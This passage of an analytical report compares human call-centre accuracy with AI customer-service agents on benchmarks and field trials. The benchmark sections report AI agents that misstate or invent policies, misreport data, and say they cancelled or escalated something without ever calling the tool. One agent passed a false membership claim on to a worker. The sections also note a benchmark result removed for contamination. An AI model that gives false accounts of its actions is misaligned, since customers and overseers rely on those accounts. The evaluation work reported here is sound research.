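The Office of the Auditor General of Canada's *Call Centres* (2017) reports on 255 test calls to the country's tax agency, using 17 general questions. Workers gave wrong answers 29 percent of the time overall and 36 percent of the time on individual tax. They were wrong in 84 percent of calls about when interest would start on a 2015 tax assessment. Two-thirds were wrong about how long a landlord must keep the purchase papers for a rental property. The right answer was indefinitely, and a landlord who threw them away might struggle to prove the original price when selling.

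The auditors graded leniently, counting a response as correct if the worker did not know the answer but referred the caller to a more senior colleague. They found the workers always courteous, so a caller could not have recognized a wrong answer by the worker's manner.

Auditors tested the agency again between February and May 2025, making 167 calls. This time they could also listen to recordings of real calls, which the agency's old telephone system could not record. They chose 51 recordings for each of three subjects and separated general questions from account-specific ones, which require the worker to open the caller's file. The accuracy rates below come from the Office of the Auditor General of Canada's *Canada Revenue Agency Contact Centres* (2025).

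| Subject | Test calls (general questions) | Recorded calls, general questions | Recorded calls, account questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual tax | 17% | 50% | 93% |
| Benefits | 56% | 89% | 98% |
| Business tax | 54% | 80% | 71% |

Measured accuracy in test calls about individual tax fell from 64 percent in 2017 to 17 percent in 2025. The true drop is probably smaller, because the questions were different and the 2025 audit does not mention counting a referral as correct. A few hard questions could account for much of the drop.

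Workers did better in the recordings than in the test calls, partly because real callers often ask for simpler things. Some of the general callers only wanted the contact details of another office, whereas every test call was about tax. Around 45 percent of the questions in the recordings were about the agency's online portal. An account question could be about an error code at login or the progress of an application for child benefit. The 93 percent therefore measures how well workers handle files and technical problems as much as how well they know tax.

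The 50 percent figure for general questions is based on very few calls. Of the 51 recordings on individual tax, the published percentages fit only if 8 were general calls, 4 of them accurate, and 43 were account calls, 40 of them accurate. With 4 accurate calls out of 8, the 95 percent confidence interval for the true rate is about 22 to 78 percent.

The Canada Revenue Agency accepted the audit's findings and replied in a briefing for a parliamentary committee, *Standing Committee on Public Accounts (PACP)* (2025). It called the 17 percent score "concerning" but noted that 167 calls is a small sample. The sample behind that score was even smaller, because the 167 calls covered all three subjects. But even if only 30 calls were about individual tax, a score of 17 percent would be hard to reconcile with a true accuracy rate above about a third. The agency would have had a better case if it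 had questioned how typical the questions were.

It also stressed that about 80 percent of its calls concern a particular taxpayer's file. It said its own reviews found 94 percent accuracy on those calls, and that the Auditor General had confirmed this figure. The recordings support the figure for individual tax and benefits, but not for business tax, where 71 percent of account answers were accurate.

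### Why employers' own figures are higher

Each of these lines had its own internal quality review, and the employer's results were always better than the auditors'.

| Line and period | Accuracy, employer's review | Accuracy, test calls |
|---|---|---|
| Medicare, April 2004 | about 94% | 39–69%, depending on the question |
| Medicare, July 2004 | 89% | 61% |
| Medicare, early 2006 | 93% | 67% |
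| Canadian tax, 2016–17 | 94% | 71% |
| Canadian tax, 2024–25 | 94% | 17–56%, depending on the subject |

CMS, not GAO, commissioned the test in the first row, hiring consultants to place 49 calls about the new drug card and drug benefit. In the same month, a subcontractor scored the line at 94 percent.

Part of the gap exists because an employer reviews a sample of all its calls, including the easy ones, while auditors tend to ask general questions that require knowledge of the rules. The 94 percent figure for Medicare covered every topic, while the consultants asked only about a confusing new one. An employer that publishes a single average is not lying, but the average is a poor guide to how often callers with hard questions get the right answer.

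The rest comes from how employers review calls. On the Medicare line, a call could pass if the worker gave some correct information without fully answering the question. On the doctors' lines, a referral could count as accurate. Reviewers there had to check only three of the more than 1,700 calls each worker answered per month, and in most centres only one of the three had to be from a doctor.

Canadian workers in 2017 usually knew when somebody was assessing them. In one method, a reviewer sat beside the worker and listened. In another, colleagues called pretending to be taxpayers, but workers told the auditors that they often recognised the voice. Many telephones also showed that the call came from a testing line. Workers could not detect remote listening, but only three of the nine centres had it, and workers had to volunteer for it. A separate agency test of the business and individual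 lines in 2016 found that 20 percent of answers were wrong. That is much closer to the auditors' result than the 6 percent found by the agency's main programme.

By 2025 the agency was scoring recordings, and the auditors checked 51 of its reviews. The reviewers had been roughly right about accuracy. They had passed 87 percent of the individual-tax calls, and the auditors judged 84 percent accurate. The reviewers were less reliable on completeness. The auditors found complete answers in only 74 percent of the individual-tax calls, 60 percent of the benefits calls and 50 percent of the business calls, although the agency had passed all of the business calls. (Judging by the percentages, only about ten of the reviews concerned business tax.) In one case a reviewer had assessed a single answer and marked the call accurate, although the worker's other answers were wrong. The auditors also found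 that when a review revealed a mistake, nobody corrected what the caller had been told.

An AI agent scored on the same checklist would benefit from the same leniency. A company could then truthfully report that its AI agent and its service workers both score 94 percent, even though half the answers from each leave out something the customer needed.

### What the workers were rewarded for

The Canadian agency's scorecard for its workers helps explain why accuracy was poor. The Office of the Auditor General of Canada lists the weights:

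| What the agency scored | Weight |
|---|---|
| Average handling time | 22.5% |
| Keeping to the schedule | 22.5% |
| Checking the caller's identity | 11.25% |
| Communication | 11.25% |
| Behaviour | 10% |
| Accurate and complete answers | 9% |
| Action and process | 6.75% |
| Policy and procedure | 6.75% |

Speed and punctuality together counted for 45 percent, five times as much as being right. To keep to the schedule, staff had to take calls until one minute before a break and tell a supervisor if a call delayed lunch by 15 minutes or more. Between January 2024 and March 2025, staff sent more than 180,000 emails asking for schedule changes to be entered by hand.

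Under these weights, a worker who is unsure of an answer has little reason to look it up. In the general test calls, workers spent about 17 minutes with the caller, and 27 percent of that was hold time while they searched for information or transferred the call. A confident guess saves time and carries no penalty unless a reviewer picks that call and notices the mistake. The weights did little to discourage errors, but the audit does not prove that they caused them, since the agency did not compare workers under different scorecards.

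Workers also got little help in improving. The agency spent over 130,000 hours on reviews in 2024–25, which led to about 2,200 hours of coaching, feedback or training, less than half an hour per worker. The agency has since cut the number of reviews per worker from eight a month to five, and promised that by September 2026 it will finish revising the scorecard to give accuracy more weight.

An employer can raise accuracy fairly quickly if it finds out which questions its workers get wrong. In 2001, after an audit found that its telephone line had missed its targets, the US tax authority identified the types of question that workers got wrong, trained the workers who needed it most and made individual managers responsible for particular topics. Within a year, GAO reports, accuracy rose from 79 to 85 percent on questions of tax law and from 88 to 91 percent on questions about a caller's own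 return.

### Getting through at all

These accuracy rates apply only to callers who reached a worker, and most calls to the Canadian tax agency never reached one. In 2017 the agency's standard was to answer within two minutes about 80 percent of the time. It met this standard by keeping new callers out of the queue when the wait approached two minutes. Staff gave them a busy signal or a recorded message, or sent them to the automated system. In the year to March 2017 the agency blocked 29 million of 53.5 million calls, and workers answered 32 percent. The agency reported that about 90 percent of callers got through, because it ignored blocked calls and counted anyone who eventually reached either a worker or the automated system.

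Starting in 2019–20, the agency lowered the standard to answering 65 percent of calls within 15 minutes. This was much weaker but perhaps more honest, since a new telephone system let callers wait in a queue instead of hearing a busy signal. The agency has met the new standard in only one year. In 2024–25 it answered 18 percent of calls within 15 minutes, and the average wait was 31 minutes, double the previous year's. It had cut its workforce by 22 percent while calls rose by 30 percent.

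In autumn 2024 the agency also resumed turning callers away from the queue. That year it sent 8.6 million calls to the automated system without offering the caller a worker. Workers answered 32 percent of all calls, the same share as eight years before.

Service was better for callers in Canada's three northern territories, whose calls the system moves up the queue. When auditors placed 17 calls through the northern lines, the agency met its standard.

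As with the US Social Security line, the agency's satisfaction figure did not reflect most of this. The agency reported that 77 percent of callers were satisfied, but its surveys covered less than 2 percent of answered calls and included no one who had failed to reach a worker.

### A baseline for individual tax

The Canadian figures are detailed enough to work out a rough human baseline for calls about individual tax. Roughly 20 percent of answered calls are general and 80 percent concern the caller's account. Using the accuracy rates from the recordings:

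0.20 × 50% + 0.80 × 93% = 84%

If the 17 percent from the test calls is a better guide to general questions, the result is lower:

0.20 × 17% + 0.80 × 93% = 78%

Replacing 50 percent with 17 percent changes the overall result by only six percentage points, because general questions are a small part of the work. Someone who read only the 17 percent headline would greatly underestimate these workers.

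The calculation changes if it includes everyone who called. In 2024–25 the agency received 23.05 million calls about individual tax, and workers answered 7.16 million of them, or 31 percent. Multiplying this by the first accuracy rate gives the share of calls in which somebody got an accurate answer from a worker:

0.31 × 84% = 26%

With the lower accuracy rate, the figure is 24 percent. An employer could defend any of these numbers as "human performance". An AI agent that answered every call with 60 percent accuracy would fall well short of the 84 percent figure but more than double the 26 percent one.

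The 20 percent share of general calls is for all three subjects combined, and the share for individual tax may differ. If it were 40 percent, the first result would be 76 percent instead of 84. The calculation also doesn't require answers to be complete. Adding that requirement lowers the 84 percent to about 76.

Counting calls also exaggerates how many people went without help, because people who fail to get through often try again. The Canada Revenue Agency estimates that 16 or 17 million people make the 25 to 32 million calls it receives each year. Workers answered 10.4 million calls on all lines in 2024–25, so up to about 63 percent of callers may have reached a worker at least once. Others got what they needed from the automated system. But poor accuracy may cause some of the repeat calls, because some people who get a wrong answer call back to check it.

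The share of calls answered can change much faster than the accuracy of the answers. The agency extended the contracts of 850 workers, set out to rehire about 400 more, and reported answering 70 percent of calls in one week of September 2025. If that rate held for individual tax calls and the agency counted calls in the same way, the 26 percent would rise to 59 percent with no change in accuracy.

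### Six questions for the chatbots

In 2025, the Canadian auditors also put six tax questions, two on each subject, to Charlie, the agency's chatbot for general inquiries, and to publicly available AI tools. Charlie got two right, while the public tools got five. Charlie's answers tended to be brief, with little context.

The public tools' score of 5 out of 6 is more fairly compared with the workers' average accuracy in test calls across the three subjects, which was about 42 percent. Comparing it with the workers' 17 percent on individual tax is unfair to them, because only two of the six questions concerned that subject.

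Six questions are too few to measure accuracy well, since one different question could have changed either score by 17 points. With 2 right out of 6, the 95 percent confidence interval for Charlie's true accuracy runs from about 10 to 70 percent, so it may have been far worse than the workers or considerably better. For the public tools the interval is 44 to 97 percent. They may well have beaten the workers on questions of this kind, since even the bottom of that range is slightly above the workers' 42 percent. But both intervals are calculated as if the questions were drawn at random from what taxpayers ask, and auditors chose these.

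Neither result applies to account questions, which make up most of the work. Charlie and the public tools have no access to taxpayers' files, so they could not have looked up the progress of a child benefit application or helped a 90-year-old prove their identity, a task that took one worker in the recordings more than nine minutes.

The agency was meanwhile expanding a trial of a generative chatbot, which composes its own answers. The chatbot answered more than 1.5 million questions from April to August 2025, and the agency planned to expand its source material from 6,000 web pages to over 18,000 by early November. In its briefing, the agency reported how many questions the chatbot had answered and how fast use was growing, but not how many of the answers were right.

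## Simulated tasks: how AI agents succeed and fail

Asking a chatbot six questions can't show whether it would handle a whole request properly or give the same answer twice. Researchers test both with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of automatically scored tasks. In a customer service benchmark, an AI agent talks to a simulated customer and can change records in an invented company's database, so it can fail hundreds of times without harming anyone.

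### The simulated customer

In τ-bench, the benchmark that includes Mei Davis's refund, a second language model plays the customer. It gets a short brief with the customer's name, what she wants and sometimes her mood. (Davis is "in debt and sad today, but very brief".) The AI agent never sees the brief and must find out what the customer wants by asking. The simulated customer sees only the messages, not the AI agent's searches of the database.

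Scoring by the final state of the database works only if each task has one correct ending. If a brief did not say which card to use, for example, the simulated customer might pick a different one each time, and some correct transactions would count as failures. Yao and colleagues therefore wrote each brief by hand, ran an AI agent on it and revised the wording until they found no ambiguity. They ended up with 115 tasks in the online shop and 50 at an airline.

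### Succeeding every time

The simulated customer's wording varies from run to run, and the AI agent's replies vary with it. An AI agent can therefore succeed at a task once and fail at the same task an hour later. Yao and colleagues proposed a measure of consistency called pass^k, the probability that an AI agent succeeds in all of k independent attempts at the same task, averaged over all the tasks. For a single task with a probability p of success on each attempt:

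pass^k = p^k

At 90 percent per attempt, the chance of eight successes in a row is 0.9^8, or about 43 percent.

Researchers don't know p, so they run the task n times, count the c successes and work out what share of all possible groups of k runs contains only successes:

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. With 6 successes in 8 runs, the estimate of pass^4 is 15/70, or 21 percent.

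Because pass^k is an average over tasks, it also shows whether failures are concentrated in particular tasks. Suppose two AI agents both succeed 90 percent of the time. The first has a 90 percent chance on every task, so its pass^8 is 43 percent. The second always succeeds at nine tasks in ten and always fails the tenth, so its pass^8 is 90 percent. GPT-4o, the best model that Yao and colleagues tested in 2024, succeeded in 61 percent of attempts at the shop tasks, and its pass^8 was a little under 25 percent. If it had had a 61 percent chance on every task, its pass^8 would have been about 2 percent, so its failures were concentrated. A company can easily find such failures by testing, but a customer whose request is one of the tasks the agent usually fails gains little by trying again.

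Most customers make a request once, so the ordinary success rate matters more to them than pass^k. Consistency matters to a company that has to treat identical requests alike. Human service workers would also score worse on pass^k. On the easiest question in the 2004 Medicare test, workers answered correctly 81 percent of the time, so the chance that eight callers would all get the right answer was about 19 percent.

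### From 2024 to now

The 2024 scores are now mainly of historical interest, but some findings from that work still help in interpreting newer scores. Yao and colleagues examined 36 of GPT-4o's failures in the simulated shop. In 55 percent, the AI agent entered a wrong detail or gave the customer wrong or missing information. In 25 percent it made a decision that the rules did not support, and in 19 percent it dealt with only part of the request. One customer wanted to exchange two items. The shop allowed only one exchange per order, so the agent should have exchanged both items together. Instead, it exchanged the first and could not then exchange the second.

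They also removed the policy document. In the shop, GPT-4o's score fell only from 61 to 57 percent, so it had apparently been relying mostly on common sense. At the airline, where the baggage and fare rules are harder to guess, its score fell from 33 to 11 percent. A high score in a setting with intuitive rules is therefore weak evidence that an AI agent follows the written policy.

Yao and colleagues worked at Sierra, which sells AI customer service agents. Sierra released a second version, τ²-bench, in June 2025, with technical support tasks in which the customer also has to act, such as making a repair with a phone company's guidance. A third version, τ³-bench, followed in March 2026 and added voice calls and a much harder set of tasks at a fictional bank.

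In the bank tasks described in *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026), the AI agent has to search 698 documents, slightly more than the number of scripts on the Medicare line in 2004. A typical task requires about 19 documents and 10 tool calls, and the AI agent learns of many tools only by finding the document that mentions them. In one task, a customer wants to dispute a transaction and raise a credit limit. The bank automatically rejects an increase while a dispute is pending, so the order matters, but many AI agents handled the requests in the order the customer gave them.

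The best result in March was 25.5 percent. When Shi and colleagues gave the AI agents exactly the documents they needed, the best score was still 39.7 percent, so finding the right document was only part of the difficulty. Scores have risen quickly since then. Sierra's *τ-knowledge* reported a new best of 37.4 percent in May, with a pass^4 of 20.6 percent. At the start of December, the highest score in Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark*, an independent ranking, was 51.3 percent. Agents do much better on the older tasks. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models, runs the τ²-bench airline tasks continuously and recorded a top score of 79.9 percent in late October.

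| Tasks | Date | Best model tested | Success rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online shop | June 2024 | GPT-4o | 61.2% | Yao and colleagues |
| Airline | June 2024 | GPT-4o | 35.2% | Yao and colleagues |
| Airline (τ²-bench) | October 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 79.9% | OpenRouter |
| Bank | March 2026 | GPT-5.2 | 25.5% | Shi and colleagues |
| Bank | May 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 37.4% | Sierra |
| Bank | December 2026 | Qwen3.8 Max | 51.3% | Artificial Analysis |

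Better models may not explain the whole rise, because Sierra also changed how the AI agents could search the documents. In March they had one search method at a time, while in May they could choose among several.

All these scores come from typed conversations and may not carry over to phone calls. In March 2026 Sierra simulated callers with accents, background noise and poor connections. Voice agents completed 26 to 38 percent of tasks, while the best text agents completed about 85 percent. The most common obstacle was the identity check. If the agent misheard one letter of a name or email address, it could not open the account, and the rest of the call failed too.

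### The right result by the wrong route

A check of the final database cannot detect false passes. To count them, *CXBENCH* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 120 tasks in banking, telecommunications, insurance, healthcare, utilities and government benefits, and checked the conversation as well as the outcome.

In one banking task, a customer reports that a cash machine paid out $60 but took $100 from the account. This bank wants customers to confirm such reports in writing. Under Regulation E, a US rule on electronic payments, it must then tell the customer about this requirement, and where to send the confirmation, at the time of the report. A correct handling goes roughly like this:

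1. The AI agent looks up the customer and the transaction.
2. It works out what type of error the customer is reporting.
3. It drafts a dispute for the missing $40.
4. It tells the customer that the bank needs written confirmation and gives the address.
5. It asks the customer to confirm the details of the draft.
6. Once the customer agrees, the bank's software files the dispute.

If the AI agent leaves out the fourth step, the customer doesn't know to send a letter. The bank's database still ends up with the same dispute, so the agent would pass a check of the database either way.

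To find such omissions, Yu and colleagues use two kinds of check. A program tests whatever it can verify mechanically, such as whether the steps came in the right order. A language model, which they call the judge, compares the conversation with a checklist for that task. The judge might look for a missing disclosure or a promise that the AI agent had no authority to make. A conversation fails if it fails any item, even a minor one.

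Of the 840 conversations, 582 (69 percent) reached the right outcome, but only 116 (14 percent) also followed the required process, so four out of five apparent successes were false passes. The gap was widest in banking, where 94 percent of conversations had the right outcome but only 6 percent passed both checks. Even the best model, GLM-5.1, passed both in only 22 percent of its tasks.

### How much depends on the judge

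Most of these 466 false passes count as false only because of how the judge read the conversation. The judge alone rejected 329, the program alone rejected 38, and both rejected 99.

Yu and colleagues replaced their judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, with GPT-6 Astra and rescored 720 of the conversations. The share passing both checks changed little, from 13.9 to 14.7 percent, but scores for individual models changed more. GLM-5.1, for example, rose from 21.7 to 28.3 percent. Two AI judges can also agree and both be wrong, so comparing the judge with a person is more informative. A software engineer reviewed 120 conversations and found that 27 had followed the process. The judge passed 33, including 23 of those 27, so it was slightly more lenient overall. However, the researchers had used the same 120 conversations to refine the judge, and an engineer is not an authority on banking or insurance law.

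Someone who distrusts the judge completely can still use the program's results. The program found a broken rule in 137 of the 582 conversations with the right outcome, or 24 percent. In 47 of these, the AI agent broke a rule about reading the summary of an insurance policy before checking whether the caller was entitled to report a claim, which comes from company procedure rather than the regulations. Leaving out all 47 leaves 90 conversations, or 15 percent. The share of false passes is therefore between 15 and 80 percent, depending on how far one trusts the judge and how strictly one treats company procedure. Even 15 percent is too high for a bank to treat a correct database as proof of compliance.

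### What AI agents tell customers

An AI agent can also update the database correctly while misinforming the customer. Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, looked for such cases in the τ-bench shop and airline tasks. They tested three models, running each task four times, and used GPT-5 as the judge. They counted a success in full only if the AI agent obeyed the policy, described it correctly, reported data accurately, did what it claimed to have done, respected the customer's wishes and answered every question.

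Depending on the model and setting, between 27 and 78 percent of the successes broke at least one of these conditions. GPT-5 had the lowest rate, about 27 percent in both settings. Kimi K2 Thinking's rate was 56 percent in the shop and 38 percent at the airline, and Mistral Large 3's was 76 percent in the shop and 78 percent at the airline. When successes also had to meet these conditions, the best pass^4 was 24 percent, by GPT-5 in the shop.

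The models also failed in different ways. The following percentages are shares of each model's violations among its airline successes:

| Failure kind | GPT-5 | Kimi K2 Thinking | Mistral Large 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broke the policy | 35% | 30% | 24% |
| Misstated the policy | 30% | 48% | 26% |
| Misreported data | 5% | 17% | 28% |
| Words did not match actions | 19% | 2% | 15% |
| Ignored a wish or a question | 11% | 2% | 6% |

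Cao and colleagues read all 131 airline successes that the judge had flagged and confirmed about 95 percent of the flags. They did not review the successes that the judge had cleared, so their review can't show how many violations it missed. GPT-5 also judged its own conversations, and if it was more lenient with those, its lead over the other two models is smaller than it appears.

In the tests, AI agents skipped disclosures and handled identical requests inconsistently. They also invented policies, misreported data and claimed to have taken actions they never performed. Kimi K2 Thinking told one customer about a 48-hour free cancellation period that the airline did not offer. Mistral Large 3 told a Gold member that the membership included one free bag, when the policy allowed at least three.

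Wrong data can do as much harm as a wrong policy. Kimi K2 Thinking moved a customer to the correct flight but told him that one leg left at 5 p.m., when the record listed 11 p.m. The AI agent received full marks for the booking, but a real passenger would have planned around a departure time six hours too early. Mistral Large 3 quoted one customer a total of $282 when the prices in the airline's records came to $542.

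When an AI agent claimed an action it hadn't performed, the action was usually a cancellation or an escalation. The customer agreed, the AI agent said it would go ahead, and then it never called the tool. If the correct ending required no change to the database, the AI agent still passed.

GPT-5 made a subtler mistake with a customer named Mei Brown, who claimed to be a Gold member and demanded compensation for a delay. The agent looked up her record, which listed a regular membership, but when she asked it to escalate her complaint, it described her as a Gold member in its note to the service worker. A worker who trusted the note would have offered her compensation she was not entitled to, and an employer that looked only at the final decision would have blamed the worker.

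None of the models tested in these two studies is among the strongest of December 2026. Yu and colleagues used GPT-6 Astra as a judge but did not test it as an AI agent. Newer models probably make fewer of these mistakes, given how quickly scores on the bank tasks have risen. But a better outcome score does not guarantee better compliance. In the shop, Mistral Large 3 completed 68 percent of tasks and Kimi K2 Thinking completed 61 percent, but once violations counted, Kimi scored higher, at 27 percent to Mistral's 16.

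### Faulty tasks and obliging customers

AI agents fail some tasks because of errors in the test. Researchers at Princeton University report in *τ-bench (airline, original)* that 24 of the 50 original airline tasks have known problems, such as wrong answer keys and contradictory policies. GPT-4o's 2024 score of 35 percent may therefore understate its performance. Sierra corrected many tasks for τ³-bench, so old and new airline scores are not strictly comparable. Errors can also inflate a score. In December 2025 the Princeton team removed one AI agent's results from its *TAU-bench Airline* ranking because the examples in the agent's instructions included tasks from the test.

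Cao and colleagues found a task in which good service would have counted as a failure. A simulated customer, Sophia Taylor, wanted to cancel a cheap airline ticket because of a family emergency. The rules didn't allow her to cancel, change the date or add insurance. GPT-5 correctly refused all three requests, then offered her a new booking for $186, which the policy permitted. She accepted, but the answer key required the database to stay unchanged, so making the booking would have reduced the score to zero. GPT-5 received full marks only because she ended the conversation in the same message that accepted the offer.

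Simulated customers mostly follow their briefs. Shi and colleagues had two people with customer service experience check 194 conversations from the bank tasks, and the simulated customer made a mistake serious enough to spoil the task in only 4. But following a brief is different from behaving like a real customer, and Shi and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated customers lack the colloquial language, uneven expertise and ambiguous phrasing of real ones. None of the τ-bench customers is like the callers who described their copies as "dirty", or the man in Dallas who took each question as a reason for delay.

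Testing with simulated customers doesn't necessarily make AI agents look better than they are. In one shop task, a customer asked for a dimmer lamp with a particular power source, and the AI agent offered the wrong one. The simulated customer accepted it without checking its features. A real customer might have noticed the mistake and got the right lamp. Real customers would correct some errors and cause others, and these tests can't show which effect is larger.

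### The software around the model

Changing the software that connects a model to documents and tools can change the score as much as changing the model. On the bank tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 18 percent of the time when it searched by keyword and 25 percent when it could browse the documents as files on a computer. When it was given the right documents at the start, it succeeded 40 percent of the time.

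Software can also make some violations impossible. In CXBench's normal setup, the AI agent can draft a dispute but cannot file it. The software files the dispute only after the customer has confirmed the details, so the agent can't skip that confirmation.

Yu and colleagues also tried letting GPT-5.4 file cases itself. The share of conversations passing both checks fell from 21 percent to below 1 percent, mostly because of checks that penalised direct filing. Without those checks the share was 18 percent, and the remaining difference could easily be due to chance. Yu and colleagues also write that both arrangements used the same recorded conversations, yet they report right outcomes in 64 percent of cases for one and 68 percent for the other, without explaining why. The experiment therefore can't show whether the restriction made the AI agent more careful about anything else.

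A published score therefore describes one model with one set of tools and one policy. A company that buys an AI agent built on the same model may get better or worse compliance, depending on what its own developers have built around the model.

### No scores for service workers

None of the studies described here gave service workers the same tasks under the same rules as the AI agents. For the bank tasks, two reviewers checked every task and worked through at least one correct solution by hand, using only the documents it required. This shows that a careful person can do the tasks when given the right documents, but not how often a service worker would succeed with 698 documents to search and a customer waiting. The experts who helped with CXBench, and Cao and colleagues, judged the AI agents' conversations but did not serve the simulated customers.

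Without human scores, nobody can say whether 51 percent on the bank tasks is better or worse than a service worker would do. The 61 percent accuracy that auditors measured for workers on the Medicare line isn't comparable, because those workers answered single questions and changed no records. The bank tasks often combine several requests, and their designers wanted them to be hard for AI agents.

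CXBench's 14 percent has the same problem. Service workers might also do badly if one minor omission were enough to fail a call, as the incomplete answers on Canada's tax line suggest. But a bank employee who handles disputes every day might mention the letter almost every time. The CXBench result is consistent with both possibilities, so it doesn't support a company's claim that its AI agent is as compliant as its staff, or a critic's claim that the agent is less compliant.

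Comparing AI agents with human service workers on these tasks would be practical. The simulated customers communicate in writing, so a worker could type replies and use the same tools through an ordinary screen.

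## Field experiments: AI agents and workers serving real customers

Field experiments provide part of the comparison with human workers that simulated tasks lack. But in some of the best-documented trials, a service worker supervises the AI agent, or the AI only advises the worker.

### Alibaba's supervised AI agent

*Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial that Alibaba ran in August 2024 on Taobao, its main shopping platform in China. Taobao's service workers answer customers remotely by chat and earn a rate per chat that rises or falls with a quality bonus. Their work is routinized, with decision trees that set out the replies and actions for common problems. Alibaba gave 302 randomly chosen workers an AI agent to supervise, while another 345 worked without one. The 647 workers handled 680,676 chats that month, which included the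 two weeks before the AI agent started and the 17 days after.

The AI agent took only standard requests, which made up 5.8 percent of the chats. Alibaba labelled chats as standard in both groups, so the AI agent's chats can be compared with similar ones that workers handled. A supervising worker could watch the AI agent's chats on a separate screen and take one over at any time. Monitoring software also escalated a chat if the customer seemed frustrated or the request had moved beyond what the AI agent could do. The worker handled all other chats, typically about three at once.

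Wang and colleagues compared how each group's results changed once the AI agent started:

| Chats | Duration | Repeat contact within 7 days | Rating (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard requests | −16.8% | +2.3 points (not significant) | −0.41 |
| All other requests | −1.8% | +0.2 points (not significant) | +0.09 |
| All chats | −3.2% | +0.3 points (not significant) | +0.06 (not significant) |

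Customers with standard requests finished sooner but liked the service less. Their repeat contact did not change significantly when Wang and colleagues analyzed the data by day (95 percent confidence interval about −0.6 to +5.2 points), but the same analysis by hour showed a significant rise of 2.5 points. The AI agent may therefore have left slightly more problems unsolved.

The human baseline was modest. Across all the chats, the average rating was 3.57 out of 5, and 43 percent of chats led to another contact about the same issue within seven days. These figures include the AI agent's chats, but there were too few to change them much. In the two weeks before the AI agent started, the groups' average ratings were 3.54 and 3.57, and their repeat contact rates were 44 and 45 percent.

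The small improvement in the other chats came from the workers. With the AI agent taking some of the load, they switched away from these customers less often. They may also have had a financial reason to concentrate on these chats, which counted toward the quality bonus, while standard requests paid by volume alone. A company that compared only the AI agent's chats with the workers' chats would miss this benefit and overlook that the AI agent had made the workers' jobs easier.

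### Why some rescues failed

One of the Taobao customers had paid 653 for a product and received a refund of only 598. The AI agent apologised, then said the refund had gone through without a problem. The customer kept asking where the money was. A worker took over, found that the refund request had left out a service fee, and refunded the rest. If the customer had believed the AI agent, the company's records would have shown a short chat and no repeat contact.

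Workers took over about two-thirds of the AI agent's chats. To see how well this went, Wang and colleagues matched 11,069 of the AI agent's chats with comparison-group chats that had similar customers, problems and opening messages.

| What happened | Share of chats | Duration | Repeat contact | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI agent finished alone | 35.0% | −48% | no clear change | −0.86 |
| Software escalated a technical problem | 44.1% | +21% | no clear change | no clear change |
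| Software escalated a frustrated customer | 8.6% | +50% | +6.0 points | −0.93 |
| Worker stepped in unprompted | 12.3% | +10% | −3.2 points (weak evidence) | −0.52 |

(Wang and colleagues analysed the logarithm of duration and read the results directly as percentages. This makes little difference for small changes, but it turned the 48 percent cut in the first row into 64.6 percent. The table uses the exact conversions.)

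Technical problems added time, but customers ended up about as satisfied as if a worker had served them throughout. The software usually detected these problems early, while the customer was still fairly patient, but it tended to detect frustration late, after several fruitless exchanges. The worker then had to calm an angry customer, which is emotional labour, as well as solve the problem.

Workers also tried less hard in these chats. After taking over, they sent an average of 8.9 messages, compared with 10.0 after a technical escalation. They asked fewer useful questions, offered weaker solutions, and took the initiative in 44 percent of these chats, compared with 58 percent of the technical ones. They showed about as much empathy in both. Wang and colleagues suggest that workers gave up on customers they thought they could no longer satisfy. The pay rules may have contributed, since a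 worker gained nothing from a good rating on a standard request.

The comparison probably exaggerates how badly these rescues went. The software picked out customers who became frustrated during the chat, but Wang and colleagues could match them only on how the chat began. The matched chats must therefore have included some customers who became frustrated and others who stayed calm. A group of only frustrated customers would have given lower ratings whoever served them.

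The same problem makes the first row more striking. In these chats, neither the software nor the worker identified a need to intervene, so the selection should have favoured the AI agent. Customers came back no more often than usual, yet they rated the service almost a full point lower. Weighted by its share of chats, this group accounts for about two-thirds of the total fall in ratings, so better interventions would have recovered only part of it. Wang and colleagues attribute the low ratings to how the AI agent communicates. The unchanged repeat contact fits that explanation, but they did not test it.

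### When the AI advises the worker

In other trials, a service worker deals with the customer while an AI suggests what to say. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied 5,172 chat workers at a software company and found that workers resolved about 15 percent more problems per hour with the assistant. The company introduced the assistant gradually rather than by random assignment, so the estimate depends on comparing workers who got it earlier with those who got it later. Customer satisfaction changed little on average.

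Alibaba ran a randomized trial of a similar assistant in January and February 2024. *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) covers 5,940 Taobao workers with less than a year in the job, about half of whom received the assistant. It suggested a diagnosis of the customer's problem and a solution. Workers could send a suggestion with one click, edit it or ignore it, and they used one in only about a fifth of their chats.

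With access to the assistant, workers identified the problem 7.9 percent faster, but whole chats became only 1.1 percent shorter. Ratings rose by 0.04 points. Repeat contact within three days did not change, perhaps because the assistant gave workers no new powers, such as the ability to give refunds that company rules did not allow.

These averages combine very different effects on different workers. Access to the assistant raised ratings by an estimated 0.81 points among the fifth of workers with the lowest ratings before the trial. Among the top fifth, it lowered ratings by 0.28 points and increased repeat contact by 0.9 percentage points. These top workers seem to have used the time saved to start chats with other customers, which made them slower to reply in the chats they already had open.

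The estimate for the weakest workers may be too high. People who have an unusually bad month tend to do better in the next one without any help. Ratings of the weakest workers who had the assistant rose by 0.80 points in total, almost exactly the effect that Ni and colleagues attribute to the assistant, so their estimate attributes none of the rise to this rebound.

In a third trial, Zhang and Narayandas (2026) tested AI suggestions in online chats. According to Wang and colleagues, the suggestions sped up replies and improved customers' mood in some chats, but worked poorly when the customer had already been through a service failure. The Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Fast-Talking AI Chat Agent* summarises Zhang and Narayandas's work.

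For a business choosing today between an AI agent and its staff, the realistic alternative to the agent is often a worker with an AI assistant. At Taobao, including the assistant would barely change the average, but it would considerably raise a baseline set by the weakest workers. A baseline set by the best workers might be higher without the assistant. Because the gains at Taobao and at the software company took such different forms, a business would have to measure its own staff with the tools they actually use.

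The Alibaba trials also show how quickly a baseline can change. Taobao gave the assistant to all workers in this part of its service the day after the assistant's trial ended. It tested the AI agent six months later, so at least some of the comparison group may already have been using AI suggestions.

### Debt collectors and job interviewers

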